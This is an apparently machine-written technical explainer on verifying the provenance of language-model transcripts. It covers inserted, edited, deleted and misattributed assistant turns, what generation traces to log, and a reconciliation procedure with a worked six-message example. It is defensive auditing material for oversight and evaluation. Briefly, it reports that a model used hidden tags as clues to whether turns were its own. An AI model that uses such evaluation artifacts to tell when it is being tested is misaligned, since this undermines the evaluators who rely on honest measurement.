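# Provenance of language-model transcripts: matching assistant turns to recorded generations

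## What does a transcript record, and who can write in it?

A transcript is the stored list of messages from a conversation with a language model, or from a run in which a model uses tools to work on a task. Each message has a role: "user" for whoever gives the instructions, "assistant" for the model, and "tool" for the output of a program that the model asked to run. Developers train models on transcripts, evaluators score transcripts, and investigators review them after something goes wrong. The software around the model writes the list, including the labels, and can label any text "assistant", so readers who naturally take that label to mean that the model wrote the text may be wrong. The most direct way to establish a message's provenance, meaning where it came from, is to compare the transcript with records made when the model produced its output.

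### How the list grows

The software around the model is called the harness. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes its work as a loop. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it, sends back the results, and repeats until the task is done.

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* states, "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude." By default, the service keeps nothing between requests, so the caller sends the full history every time, including the model's earlier replies as assistant messages. (A beta feature lets Anthropic hold the conversation instead, for at most an hour after its last use.) In the worked example, the first request contains a greeting, and the model returns "Hello!". The second request contains the greeting, an assistant message reading "Hello!", and a new question. The programmer typed that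 assistant message by hand, but the request could be identical if the model had produced it.

The model's reply arrives with an identifier, the model's name, the reason generation stopped and a token count. According to Anthropic's reference documentation, a message in the next request needs only a role and content. So the harness drops the details that link the text to a particular generation when it appends the reply to the transcript, unless it saves them elsewhere.

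### What reaches the model

A model reads tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one and that it handles as numbers. Two conversions lie between the message list and the model. A chat template lays the messages out as one long text, with markers at the boundaries to show whose turn begins, and a tokenizer cuts that text into tokens. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, write the path as

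*p* = Tok(Template(*C*)),  *a* ~ π(· | *p*)

where *C* is the list of messages that the harness has built, *p* is the resulting prompt in tokens, and *a* is the response that the model π samples given *p*. One output sampled in response to one input is a generation.

The template marks a hand-written assistant message exactly as it marks one the model generated, so only the content could reveal the difference. The same text can also correspond to more than one sequence of tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, a model sampled the word "having" as "h" and "aving", but the tokenizer later split it into "hav" and "ing". A person reading the transcript cannot see this difference, but a program can detect it by comparing token records.

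Prefill is assistant text that someone other than the model supplies and that the model then continues or uses as context for its answer. Anthropic uses the word only for text in the last message of the list. In its example, the caller asks a multiple-choice question and supplies the opening "The answer is (", Claude Opus 4.5 returns the letter C, and the caller's code joins the two. If a transcript stores the joined sentence as one assistant message, the model wrote only the letter C and the caller wrote the rest. Claude models after the 4.5 generation reject a request that ends with prefill, but they still accept hand-written assistant messages earlier in the list. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) counts an invented past reply as a form of prefill too.

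### How a history departs from what happened

Malice is not needed for any of the following; ordinary software does all of it.

- An inserted turn is an assistant message that the model did not generate in that conversation. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, has a function that, in the words of OpenClaw's *WebChat*, "appends an assistant note directly to the transcript" without running the agent. Deepgram offers something similar for voice agents: the caller supplies a sentence and the agent speaks it.
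- An edited turn is one that the model generated and something later changed. Before its release 2026.1.22, OpenClaw removed certain tags from assistant text before saving it, as OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* records.
- A deleted turn is missing altogether. The same old releases dropped assistant turns that had ended in an error and were empty.
- Reordered turns are all present but in the wrong sequence. Joshi describes what happens when a harness stores each part of a reply as it closes: the model's opening sentence can land after the tool call that it introduced.
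- A misattributed turn stands under the wrong author. When a provider is overloaded, a harness may switch to a backup model, perhaps another vendor's, and Joshi notes that some harnesses announce the switch but leave the later replies unmarked.

Misattribution also affects the other roles. When an OpenClaw agent sends a prompt into another session, the transcript stores it under the "user" role because providers' formats require that. OpenClaw adds a tag and a visible marker to show that no human user wrote the prompt, but software that reads only the role field will miss both.

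### OpenClaw's rules for changing histories

OpenClaw's published rules are detailed enough for a reader to tell changes to the stored record from changes to what the model receives. According to OpenClaw's *Session state on disk*, the transcript is stored as append-only rows in a database. Each row contains its own identifier and its parent's, so the history forms a tree. OpenClaw rebuilds the model's context from these rows, and most of the repairs apply to that rebuilt copy.

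| Occasion | Copy sent to the model | Stored transcript |
|---|---|---|
| A reply failed or stopped early and is empty | OpenClaw drops it | The original row stays, with its error and usage |
| The output limit cut off a reply that held only reasoning | OpenClaw omits it | No change |
| A tool call has no result | OpenClaw adds a stand-in error result | No change |
| Reasoning signatures date from before a compaction (Claude models) | OpenClaw strips them | No change |
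| An operator injects an assistant note | OpenClaw filters it out on Amazon Bedrock | Gains an assistant row |
| A user stops a reply partway | Depends on what the reply contained | Gains the partial text, marked as aborted |

The repairs exist largely because providers reject malformed histories. For example, each tool call must be paired with its result. If a result is separated from its call, OpenClaw moves it back only when exactly one unanswered call could match it, and drops ambiguous extras. If no result exists, OpenClaw inserts a placeholder saying that the outcome is unknown and that the model should check before repeating anything with side effects. The documentation warns that such a placeholder does not prove that the tool did not run.

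Some providers return a model's reasoning with a signature, an opaque string that they check when the reasoning is sent back in a later request. On newer Claude models, the signature also depends on the history before it. Compaction shortens a history to fit the model's input limit, which changes that earlier text and may cause the provider to reject the request. OpenClaw therefore removes the old signatures, then the reasoning blocks that no longer have one. If this leaves a message empty, OpenClaw inserts a short note that reasoning was omitted, which the model then receives under the assistant role.

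None of this changes the stored rows, and OpenClaw says elsewhere that it deliberately does not "fix up" transcripts. Under an earlier version of its rules, however, a repair pass could rewrite the session file on disk before loading it, after making a backup. Bedrock rejects assistant messages with no content, so the pass added fallback text to failed turns that were empty. Someone reading such a file without the backup would find an assistant message that no model generated. The reliability of an OpenClaw transcript therefore depends on which release wrote it.

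Append-only storage does not guarantee that assistant entries are model output. OpenClaw lists four cases in which its chat interface adds assistant entries outside a normal run: injected notes, replies to commands that no agent handled, partial text from aborted replies, and supplements for media files. Extensions can also add messages, which enter the model's context and which OpenClaw can hide from the terminal display. Nous Research's *Session Storage* describes a stricter arrangement in Hermes, another agent harness, where one gateway process is the only writer of the main session records and other programs must submit their input to it. Having a single writer leaves fewer places to look when an entry seems wrong, but it does not establish whether the entry came from the model.

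OpenClaw's on-screen history shortens long messages, skips hidden entries and strips some markup, so a screenshot is weak evidence of what the database holds and weaker evidence of what the model received.

Outsiders can supply false assistant turns as well, and Wang and colleagues cite work that found the weakness widespread among current models.

### What goes wrong when readers trust the label

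The consequences are most mechanical in training. Reinforcement learning makes the tokens a model sampled more or less probable, depending on the reward that followed, and the calculation assumes that the model sampled those tokens from that prompt. In the setting that He and colleagues study, the harness controls the message list and the training system receives only pairs of prompt and response. They require any longer sequence built from the pairs to preserve the prompt behind each response. If a trainer works from the transcript instead, an inserted message counts as a choice the model made, and an edit early in the history changes the context in which every later choice appears to have been made. Such data is called off-policy because the samples come from something other than the model being trained, or from different conditions. He and colleagues report that these mismatches, along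 with related problems in assembling the samples, can make training ineffective or unstable if uncorrected.

Training a model to imitate text by other authors is fine if the developers know they are doing it. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on how agents find the right tools, gives a usable account of where its training turns came from. Its retail data consists of 636 turns from real runs by seven models on τ², a benchmark of customer-service agents. Of its 856 telecom turns, the researchers wrote 531 in-house. The other 325 are synthetic, and the table lists each under the model whose run seeded it. So "Gemini 3 Flash, 166 turns" means that 166 turns were derived from that model's runs, not necessarily that the model wrote them. A copy of the dataset that kept only the model names would lose this distinction.

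An evaluation can credit or blame the wrong party. Some evaluations deliberately insert text into the model's turns, and others replay transcripts from different models, as Wang and colleagues describe. A score for the whole transcript then reflects both the model's conduct and someone else's. Transcripts can also change unintentionally. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, the evaluation framework they used, had inserted hidden tags into assistant messages when it reloaded them, and that at least one model used the tags as a clue to authorship.

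Identical "user" rows can also call for different verdicts on the assistant, depending on which component produced them. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, tells the judge that scores the conversation how to treat these rows. In systems that convert speech to text first, the rows are the converter's output. If the caller said "Kin" and the row reads "Kim", the judge should not penalise the assistant for acting on "Kim". The judge gets a different note when the assistant hears the audio directly.

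Details matter most when reconstructing an incident, and tool entries can be as misleading about them as assistant entries. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in a one-shot run (a single run without a chat window). In all three trials, the harness immediately recorded the result "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. In another run, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but that command also finished. Conversely, after a crash, a call that never started is still marked "outcome unknown". An investigator who took these entries literally would conclude that a completed action had failed, or would spend time investigating one that never began. All of these results come from Joshi's own harness, so they show that such records occur but not how often. The general observation that memory, database and screen can differ after a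 crash seems hard to dispute, given how many separate copies a harness keeps.

### Origin, alteration and completeness

These failures raise three separate questions: who produced a message, whether anyone changed it afterwards, and whether the record is complete. Answering one does not answer the others. An injected note may be unaltered since it entered the database, even though the model did not write it. A reply with its tags removed came from the model but was changed slightly afterwards. If someone deletes a damaging reply from a run, the remaining assistant messages can all be the model's own, word for word, but the transcript is still misleading.

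To check a message's origin, investigators need a generation trace they can match it to, meaning a record of the input and output made when the generation happened. To check whether the message was altered, they need to compare it with the exact output in that trace. Completeness is harder to check because a deleted message may leave no row to inspect, so investigators need a list of everything the model generated in the run, including the outputs that the harness discarded.

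## What has to be captured when the model generates?

A generation trace can contain only the data that passes through the point where software records the trace. A request leaves the harness through a client library (the code that calls the model's interface), sometimes passes through a proxy, and arrives at a server where an inference engine runs the model and samples its tokens. The request takes a different form at each stage, and different people control each stage.

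### Four places to record a call

The inference engine offers the most exact record because it handles the token IDs of the prompt and the sampled tokens, along with the probability the model gave to each sampled token. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects all of this from the engines that serve its models. However, the prompt does not reliably identify the run it belongs to, and the engine's record does not show what the harness later did with the reply. Whoever operates the server can alter the record. This includes a laboratory that hosts its own model, but not normally a customer of a commercial model.

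A proxy is a server that relays requests and responses between the harness and the model. It receives each request after the client library has processed it, and it works without changes to the harness's code. It can't record calls that bypass it, and it can record token IDs only if the server behind it returns them. Its operator can alter both the traffic and the log.

The client library has the context that the engine lacks. Pydantic's *Message history*, the documentation of a Python agent library, shows message records with a model name, a time, a run ID and a conversation ID. But a library's message list may differ from the request it sends. Pydantic's library, for instance, moves a system prompt in the first request into a separate field of the provider's format. A library should therefore also log the request as sent. The library usually runs in the same process as the harness, so a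 bug in the harness can change the record before it reaches the disk.

The provider's servers receive the request and send the reply, so the provider can establish which model answered. The harness operator cannot alter the provider's records, which makes them valuable in a dispute about the operator's conduct. The records don't show how the calls in a run relate to each other unless the harness sent that information. Outsiders have to request the records by ID, and the provider may no longer have them. Outsiders also cannot directly check whether the provider has changed the records.

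A team that does not host its own model usually has to capture generations with either a proxy or a library. If the harness might not be trustworthy, the proxy seems the better choice, because the harness cannot access the proxy's memory. If the proxy and the harness both record the response ID, investigators can match their records.

### The fields of a usable trace

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
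| Full input, with system prompt and tool definitions | Shows what the model was answering, including any inserted or edited turns |
| Raw output | Gives the text to compare with the assistant message, before any software strips or joins it |
| Request and response IDs | Link the trace to the provider's records and separate two identical replies |
| Model requested and model that answered | Reveal a switch to a backup model |
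| Start and end times | Put calls in order |
| Sampling settings and stop reason | Show the conditions of the call and whether a limit cut the reply off |
| Token IDs and log-probabilities | Preserve what the model sampled, which text alone may not |
| Run ID and parent-run ID | Assign a call to the main agent or to a subagent |
| Retries and errors | Account for requests that left no message |
| Cache status | Separates a new generation from a reused one |

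Investigators cannot safely infer the model's full input from the transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes agent runs in which an assistant message can include hidden reasoning, but the next call includes the earlier messages without that reasoning. The transcript can therefore contain text that was not in the model's input when it wrote its next reply.

Saving every input in full takes a lot of storage. Suppose a run starts with one message and makes 100 calls, and each call except the last adds a reply and a tool result. The finished transcript has 200 messages, but the inputs to the 100 calls contain 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 199 = 100² = 10,000 messages, nearly all repeats. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can store a repeated message once and refer to it from each call. Together with a newer compression method, this made logs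 of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*.

An overloaded provider is one reason to record both the name of the requested model and the name of the model that responded. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) also mentions fallbacks after a refusal and routing services. Sampling settings can also differ from those the caller requested. Until release 0.3.277 in October 2026, Inspect's support for Hugging Face models could run concurrent requests with the model and settings of whichever request came first. Logging only what each caller requested would not have revealed the fault.

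Token IDs reveal retokenization drift, such as when "h" and "aving" became "hav" and "ing". A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave a token, so a value of −0.21 means a probability of *e*^−0.21, or about 81%.

A "cache hit" can refer to response caching or prompt caching. With response caching, the software returns a stored reply and the model generates nothing, so messages in two transcripts can trace back to the same generation. With prompt caching, the provider reuses its earlier processing of the unchanged beginning of a prompt, but the model still samples a new reply, which is a separate generation.

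### What Inspect logs

Inspect writes a model event for each model call. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the event's contents: the model, the input messages, the available tools, the generation settings, the output, the number of retries, any error, whether the call read from or wrote to the cache, and the completion time. Separate span events each have an ID and a parent ID, so a reader can arrange the calls as a tree.

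The input and output in this event are in Inspect's own message format. Another field can hold the raw call, which is the request and response as sent between Inspect and the provider. By default, Inspect saves the raw call only for the first few calls to each model and for every call that fails. The `--log-model-api` option saves it for all calls.

Provider IDs partly make up for missing raw calls. Since release 0.3.277, Inspect has logged these IDs whether or not it keeps the raw call. Request IDs are logged with the HTTP status of every attempt, including retries, and the response ID identifies the reply. If an evaluator doubts the fortieth reply in a run with default settings, the model event gives Inspect's version of it and the raw call is probably missing, but the evaluator can give the provider an exact request to look up. UK AISI lists request IDs for OpenAI and compatible services,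 Anthropic, Groq, Mistral and Bedrock, and excludes batch mode, so some runs will have none. Later October releases added the response headers and a record of where each call was made.

When a user retries an interrupted evaluation, Inspect creates a new log but reuses the samples that the first attempt completed, so a transcript in the new log may come from generations made under the earlier run ID.

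Inspect's log contains both sides of the comparison. Meridian Labs' *Transcript API*, which documents a tool for analysing these logs, treats the main message thread and the events as separate parts of a transcript. Having both in one file makes reconciliation convenient, but anyone who can rewrite the file can change both. Inspect's `write_eval_log` function saves an edited log back to its original location. Inspect's edit history records the author and reason for changes to scores, tags and metadata made through the proper functions.

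### A trace that changed with the transcript

Before release 0.3.284, dated 25 October 2026, Inspect's logged inputs and outputs for a model call could change if an agent later edited a message in place, meaning it altered the existing message object in memory instead of creating a new one. UK AISI lists the fix in its entry for that release but does not explain the cause there. The symptom fits a common Python mistake in which two records refer to the same object, so a change made through either one appears in both.

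A made-up case shows the damage:

1. The model replies, "I deleted the backup and ran the tests." The log event and the agent's history both refer to this message object.
2. The agent makes two more calls, with the message in their inputs.
3. Code in the agent shortens the message to "I ran the tests."
4. Inspect writes the log, and the short version appears everywhere.

Reconciliation now finds a perfect match between an edited message and an edited trace, which hides the edit, whereas a missing trace would at least prompt someone to ask why. The log is also wrong about the two later calls, since it suggests that the model received the short version when it actually received the long one.

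Such an edit can be accidental. The same release fixed an Inspect function, `content_only`, that had been modifying the messages it was supposed to filter.

The trace must therefore be an independent copy. It is safest to convert the request and response to bytes as soon as the response arrives, and save them where the agent's code cannot change them. Copying only the message list is not enough, because the new list still refers to the same message objects. Repeated messages can still be safely stored once if an edited message gets a new entry and the old entry stays unchanged. For logs from before the fix, a raw call record may preserve the original wording, but with default settings most successful calls will not have one.

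### How Polar records harnesses it does not control

Polar is a system for training agents inside existing harnesses, including closed-source programs. Its developers leave the harness's code alone and change only its configuration, so that it sends model requests to Polar's gateway, a proxy. Xu and colleagues describe four steps for each request:

1. The gateway uses the web path and headers to identify which of four formats the harness uses: Anthropic's, Google's or either of OpenAI's two.
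2. It converts the request to one common format and adds fields needed for training, including a request for log-probabilities.
3. It forwards the request to the inference server and stores the request and response messages, the prompt's token IDs, the sampled token IDs, the finish reason and the log-probabilities.
4. It converts the response back to the format that the harness expects.

The gateway also launches the harness, so it can file every call under the right session. If the harness times out, the calls already captured are not lost.

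The harness's history and Polar's trace may use different formats, so even unaltered records of the same reply may have to be converted before they can be compared. When a harness requests a streamed reply, the gateway first obtains the whole reply and then imitates a stream, so timestamps on the pieces in the harness's log would be poor evidence of when the model produced them.

For training, Polar can join several calls into one sequence:

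*z* = *p*₁ ‖ *a*₁ ‖ *u*₁ ‖ *a*₂ ‖ *u*₂ ‖ … ‖ *a*ₖ

Here ‖ means "followed by", *p*₁ is the first prompt, each *a* is the reply the model sampled in one call, and each *u* is the text the harness or template added before the next call. The next prompt contains its own rendering of the previous reply, but Polar uses the tokens the engine sampled instead. A loss mask marks sampled tokens in the joined replies with 1 and added tokens with 0.

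The mask records whether the model generated each token, and the log-probabilities are misleading without it. Polar gives added tokens placeholder log-probabilities to keep the lists the same length. In the paper's sample trace, one token has a log-probability of 0.0, which is apparently a placeholder. Without the mask, a reader could take this to mean that the model sampled the token with 100% certainty, when it didn't sample it at all.

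The captured data is good enough to train on. With the Codex harness, training raised the share of SWE-bench Verified coding tasks that a small Qwen model solved from 3.8% to 26.4%, though the gains with three other harnesses were between 0.6 and 6.2 points. The sample trace is less complete as an audit record, because it includes the session, task and harness but no time, response ID or model version.

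Xu and colleagues also used Polar to produce a public dataset of 504 successful coding runs, averaging 51 assistant turns each. They describe the released conversations as messages with roles, content and tool calls, and mention no token IDs. Anyone who downloads only those conversations has to trust the "assistant" label to show which text the model generated.

### Binding a record to an exact output

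vCon is a JSON format for storing conversations, under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *vCon Generation Provenance* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes attaching a record to each piece of model-generated content. The record must include the model's name, its vendor and the time of generation. Everything else is optional, including the fields that tie the record to particular text.

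Those fields contain hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. The most important is `output_hash`:

output_hash = "sha512-" ‖ base64url(SHA-512(*output*))

SHA-512 turns the output into a fixed-length hash, which base64url encodes as text. Changing one letter of the output changes the hash, so a reader who recomputes it can detect the change. Similarly, `prompt.hash` covers the prompt, and a `content_hash` on each listed input covers an earlier part of the conversation as the model received it. A producer can also withhold a private prompt and later use its hash to prove which text it was.

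A record with only the required fields would fit any text that the model might have written at that time. The draft says that producers "should" include the output hash, and in IETF usage "should" permits exceptions. For matching transcripts to generations, the hash ought to be a "must". In the slides on *vCon Generation Provenance*, McCarthy-Howe asks the working group whether to make that change and whether it wants to adopt the proposal, which is still an individual draft and expires on 6 December 2026.

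The draft is also slightly ambiguous about what to hash. One passage refers to the content stored in the vCon, and another to the exact bytes the model produced. If software removes a tag between generation and storage, the two hashes will differ, and only a hash of the original bytes would expose the edit. The draft defines no field for a provider's response ID or token IDs. McCarthy-Howe warns that the record is an "assertion, not proof of origin", since the party that produced the content also writes the record.

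Broader rules require less. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from the open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, defines one record per model call and recommends including the response ID. But input and output messages are opt-in, software may truncate them, and the listed fields for a call include neither token IDs nor log-probabilities. The conventions were still in development when the project moved them to a separate repository, as announced in OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. The EU AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of "events". It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the period of use and the input that led to a match. A developer could apparently meet the article's wording without keeping a separate record of each generation. According to the AI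 Act Documents page on *Article 12*, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I.

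## How is each assistant message matched to a generation?

Reconciliation pairs each assistant message in the transcript with the model call that produced it, or establishes that the traces contain no such call. The procedure has five steps:

1. Convert the transcript and the traces to one format, so that differences in layout do not look like differences in content.
2. Look for a generation with the same identifier as the message.
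3. If there is none, look for a generation with exactly the same content, then for one with similar content.
4. Use each generation for only one message.
5. Check that the input to that generation agrees with the history before the message in the transcript.

The searches are easy to program. Preparing the records and checking the input take more care.

### Preparing the records

The traces have to be complete before anyone searches them. Harnesses can retry calls in the background, so a run may end before the software has written all its records. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of training agents inside existing harnesses, waits until the number of records stays the same over several checks and no record is pending, up to a time limit. A reviewer who started sooner could mistake a run's last replies for inserted turns.

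The transcript also needs preparation. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) introduces AI Sessionizer, which rebuilds sessions of the coding agent Claude Code from files already on the user's machine. Its developers chose several rules after measuring how more obvious ones failed. The project's *Conversation Assembly* gives measurements from 2,970 files with 365,825 records. These files all came from one development machine, according to the project's *Claude Code Adapter*, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

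Claude Code writes a second copy of a block of history just before it resets the model's context. Sessionizer keeps the earliest copy of each record, because the later copy is out of place and has often lost its tool output. It identifies copies by record ID. In this collection, 44,585 records had no ID. Sessionizer never treats these as duplicates, because matching on a blank ID would merge them all into one.

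A single reply can also span several records, such as one for a sentence and another for a tool call. Sessionizer joins them by message ID. Following the links from record to record instead loses a tool call in nearly one in five model calls. Grouping records by request ID could credit the model with an error notice that Claude Code wrote, because the notice can carry the request ID of a real call.

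Claude Code stores these notices under the assistant role but sets the model name to `<synthetic>`. Apache SkyWalking uses that marker to separate them from the agent's output, but keeps them in the rebuilt conversation because they show where an error interrupted it.

The comparison should treat content as structured data rather than as a string of bytes. Two tool calls with the same arguments in a different order are equal. So are two messages that differ only in their cache annotations, which mark content for the provider's prompt cache. These annotations move between requests, and Apache SkyWalking's *Unified Conversation Model* warns that a comparison that includes them fails on every pair of neighbouring requests. Tokenizers, templates and harnesses cause other harmless mismatches, but normalisation should stay narrow enough to preserve differences in meaning. For example, a rule that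 ignored words of three letters or fewer would treat "It is safe" and "It is not safe" as equal.

### Finding the right generation

An identifier can be used to find the generation to compare with a message, but it doesn't guarantee that their contents agree. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, uses a proxy next to the inference engine to record tokens as the model samples them. When the harness sends its next request, LEGO-RL aligns the request's messages with the earlier ones. System, user and tool-result messages must match exactly, but tool calls need only the same identifier and function name, because a harness may rewrite the arguments in a slightly different form.

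With Claude Code, matching tool calls by identifier resolved 207 of 222 apparent mismatches (93%). This figure does not measure how often messages fail to align in the first place.

Matching tool calls by identifier and function name suits training because the trainer uses the captured tokens, regardless of what the harness wrote later. In an audit, it would miss changes to the arguments. If someone changed a stored command from deleting `/data` to deleting `/tmp`, the call would still match because its identifier and function name would be the same. An auditor should use the identifier to find the generation and then compare the arguments too.

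When the harness has dropped the identifier, the next best way to match a message to its generation is by exact content. This works well for long, distinctive replies but badly for short ones like "Done.", which could occur dozens of times in one run.

Similar content helps to find edited turns, but the choice of measure matters. Suppose the model writes, "I moved 12 reports. Two of them replaced existing files," and the transcript contains only "I moved 12 reports." A common similarity score doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts:

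2 × 4 / (4 + 10) ≈ 0.57

A similarity cutoff of 0.8 would leave the stored message unmatched, although the model wrote every word of it. Checking whether one text contains the other finds the generation it came from. A generation found by either method is only a candidate. If the other evidence supports it, the verdict should be "edited", not "matched".

Time and position are poor substitutes for these keys. In the SkyWalking collection, 0.315% of consecutive records had a timestamp earlier than the one before, by up to 4.06 hours, mainly because error records carried the time when the failed request began. Pairing the first input with the first reply, and so on, would also go wrong quickly, because only 24% of the 361 interactions that Apache SkyWalking measured in a set of 43 conversations had exactly one input and one reply.

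Even an exact identifier may match several records. Sessionizer labels such a match "exact_ambiguous" without choosing a record. It has separate labels for unique exact matches, strong and weak inferences, conflicts, and cases with no usable evidence. A reviewer can use the same labels, which are much more informative to later readers than a yes or no.

Each generation can match only one message, except that a reply marked in the trace as a response-cache hit can reuse a generation that has already been matched.

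### The condition for a match

Song and colleagues write the calls in a run as pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ is the input to call *i* and *y*ᵢ is the model's response. Let *m*ₖ be the message at position *k* in the transcript, and let *h*ₖ be the history before it, *m*₁ to *m*ₖ₋₁. Let *N* stand for normalisation. A declared edit is a change to the history that the harness logged as a change, such as a compaction, and *D*ₖ applies all such edits that were in force at that point. An assistant message *m*ₖ matches call *i* if

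*N*(*y*ᵢ) = *N*(*m*ₖ)  and  *N*(*x*ᵢ) = *N*(*D*ₖ(*h*ₖ))

and no other message uses call *i*. If the harness declared no edits, *D*ₖ(*h*ₖ) is simply *h*ₖ. The comparison of inputs covers the conversation's messages. Reviewers should check the system prompt and tool definitions separately, because a transcript may leave them out.

The test on outputs shows that the model wrote the text, and the test on inputs shows that it did so at this point in this conversation. A transcript can contain a false turn even if almost every turn passes. Suppose a harness inserts an assistant message early in a run and sends it to the model with every later request. The false message then appears in both the transcript and the recorded inputs, so all the later replies can match. Only the inserted message fails, because no call produced it.

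Two calls may occasionally meet the condition for the same message, if a retry with the same input produced the same text. An identifier can distinguish them. Without one, the reviewer knows what the model wrote but not which call's output the harness kept.

Any call that no message uses is an unused generation and may point to a deleted reply.

### What the recorded inputs add

Comparing the stored transcript with the recorded outputs is enough to detect an edit. The recorded inputs show whether the edit reached the model, because the next call by the same agent normally includes a third copy of the message.

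| Stored message | Copy in the next input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the output | Same as the output | Nothing changed the message |
| Differs from the output | Same as the output | A person or program changed only the stored file |
| Differs from the output | Same as the stored message | The harness changed the message before the next call, and the model read the changed version |
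| Same as the output | Differs from the output | The stored file is accurate, but the model later read something else |

The case in the last row is easy to overlook because comparing the transcript with the outputs shows no mismatch. It can occur when OpenClaw repairs the copy of the transcript it sends to the model.

Later inputs can also narrow down when an edit happened. If the input to call 7 contains the original wording and the input to call 8 contains a shorter version, the harness changed the message between those calls. The input that follows an inserted turn shows whether the model received the turn as its own earlier reply. If so, the turn may have affected the model's later output; otherwise, it could mislead only the people and programs that read the file.

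Apache SkyWalking expresses the normal relation between neighbouring calls as an equation:

next input = previous input + previous reply + new messages

Comparing message lists between calls applies only to calls by the same agent with no context reset between them. Apache SkyWalking's *Session Flow* describes Sessionizer's version, which compares each call's message list with the previous call's. If the earlier list forms the beginning of the later one, Sessionizer marks the history as kept. Otherwise it marks the history as changed and counts the messages kept, changed, dropped and added. When a harness gives its messages no IDs, an edited message counts as one dropped and one added.

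Sessionizer reports separately whether the previous reply came back intact, altered, or not at all. It does not infer why a history changed. Even when a history gets shorter, as it would after compaction, the tool counts only an explicit reset record as evidence of compaction. This seems right for an audit, because inferring compaction from a shorter history could label an unexplained deletion as routine.

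Comparing neighbouring calls also reduces the number of reports. If someone edits message 10 in the stored file, the strict condition fails for every later message because the history before it is wrong. The neighbouring inputs still agree with each other, so the reviewer can trace all those failures to a single edit.

The test is only as reliable as the message lists it uses. A recorded request shows what the harness sent, but if software has reconstructed the list from other logs, the equation checks only the reconstruction. Apache SkyWalking requires each adapter, the component that reads one harness's files, to report which kind of list it used. Claude Code itself writes the files that Sessionizer reads, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement with a proxy's log.

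### Six messages and five generations

Suppose a user asks an agent whether it has changed any files. The model replies, "I have not changed any files" (generation G1), and the harness stores the reply as message A1. The user then asks the agent to archive some reports. The model calls a tool to move them (G2), and the harness stores the call as A2 with its JSON keys in a different order.

The connection drops, and the harness adds the notice "Connection lost, retrying" under the assistant role as A3. The model then generates "I moved 12 reports. Two of them replaced existing files" (G3), but A4 contains only the first sentence.

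Next, the user asks for a line for the work log. The model's reply breaks off (G4), so the harness discards it and tries again. This time the model writes "Archived the March reports" (G5), which becomes A5. Finally, the user asks whether the agent changed any existing files. The transcript contains the answer "I have not changed any files" as A6, but the traces contain no call at that point.

The harness logs a rule that it never sends its own notices to the model, so leaving A3 out of later inputs is a declared edit. The recorded input to G5 contains both sentences of G3.

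| Message | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Same text and history as G1 | Matched |
| A2 | Same arguments as G2 after parsing, and the same history | Matched |
| A3 | No generation, and the harness marked it as its own notice | Unmatched, with a known cause |
| A4 | Same history as G3, but one sentence is missing | Edited turn |
| A5 | Same text as G5, and the histories differ only because of A4 | Matched after restoring A4 |
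| A6 | Same text as G1, but A1 has used G1 and no call has this history | Unmatched, apparently inserted |

G4 remains unused. In Sessionizer's terms, the history is kept from G4 to G5 but the reply to G4 is not found, as in an identical retry. Because G5's input contains the full text of G3, the edit to A4 changed the stored file but not the model's next call.

A simple text search would miss A6 because it would find "I have not changed any files" in G1 and report a match. Comparing the number of messages and generations would miss it too. Without the harness's notice, the transcript has five assistant messages, and the model produced five generations, because the discarded retry offsets the inserted message.

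Matching each generation to at most one message leaves one copy of the sentence without a source, but identifying that copy requires checking the generations' inputs. G1 followed the user's opening question, so it belongs to A1. G4 is still unmatched, but its input ends before the user's last question, so it cannot be the source of A6 either.

No call follows A6, so we can't tell from the inputs whether the harness added the message during the run or someone added it to the file later. Together, the changes to A4 and A6 make the model appear to have hidden the replaced files, although it reported them.

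### Retries, forks and subagents

The calls in a real run rarely form a single line. A harness may retry a reply, start a subagent for part of the task, or continue from a shortened history. Song and colleagues recover this structure by building a prefix tree:

1. The root is the initial task prompt.
2. For each call, the software finds the existing node whose accumulated history matches the longest opening stretch of the new input, and attaches the call there.
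3. It compares the new input with the earlier history and reply. Whatever is left over came from outside the model, such as a tool result.
4. A call that no later call extends is a leaf. The path from the root to a leaf is one candidate conversation.

In the invented run, G1, G2 and G3 form a single line, which then forks into G4 and G5. Song and colleagues call an abandoned attempt such as G4 a dead leaf. They divide the conversations at compaction points and keep the leaf with the longest valid continuation in each segment. Length alone wouldn't decide between G4 and G5, because no call follows either one. A reviewer can still choose G5 because G4 is incomplete and the transcript contains G5's text.

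Xu and colleagues use a stricter test in Polar. A call joins an existing chain only if a key computed from its messages identifies it as a possible continuation and its prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the previous prompt. For prompts *p*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ₊₁, with |*p*ᵢ| as the number of tokens in *p*ᵢ, the token test is

*p*ᵢ₊₁[1 : |*p*ᵢ|] = *p*ᵢ

Subagents, parallel branches and rewritten histories therefore start new chains. Over three training steps, merging reduced 1,185 separate updates to 218, or about five calls per merged sequence. The token test covers the previous prompt but not the reply that followed, so the two prompts could still pass if a harness changed that reply before the next request. An auditor who uses this test should compare the reply too.

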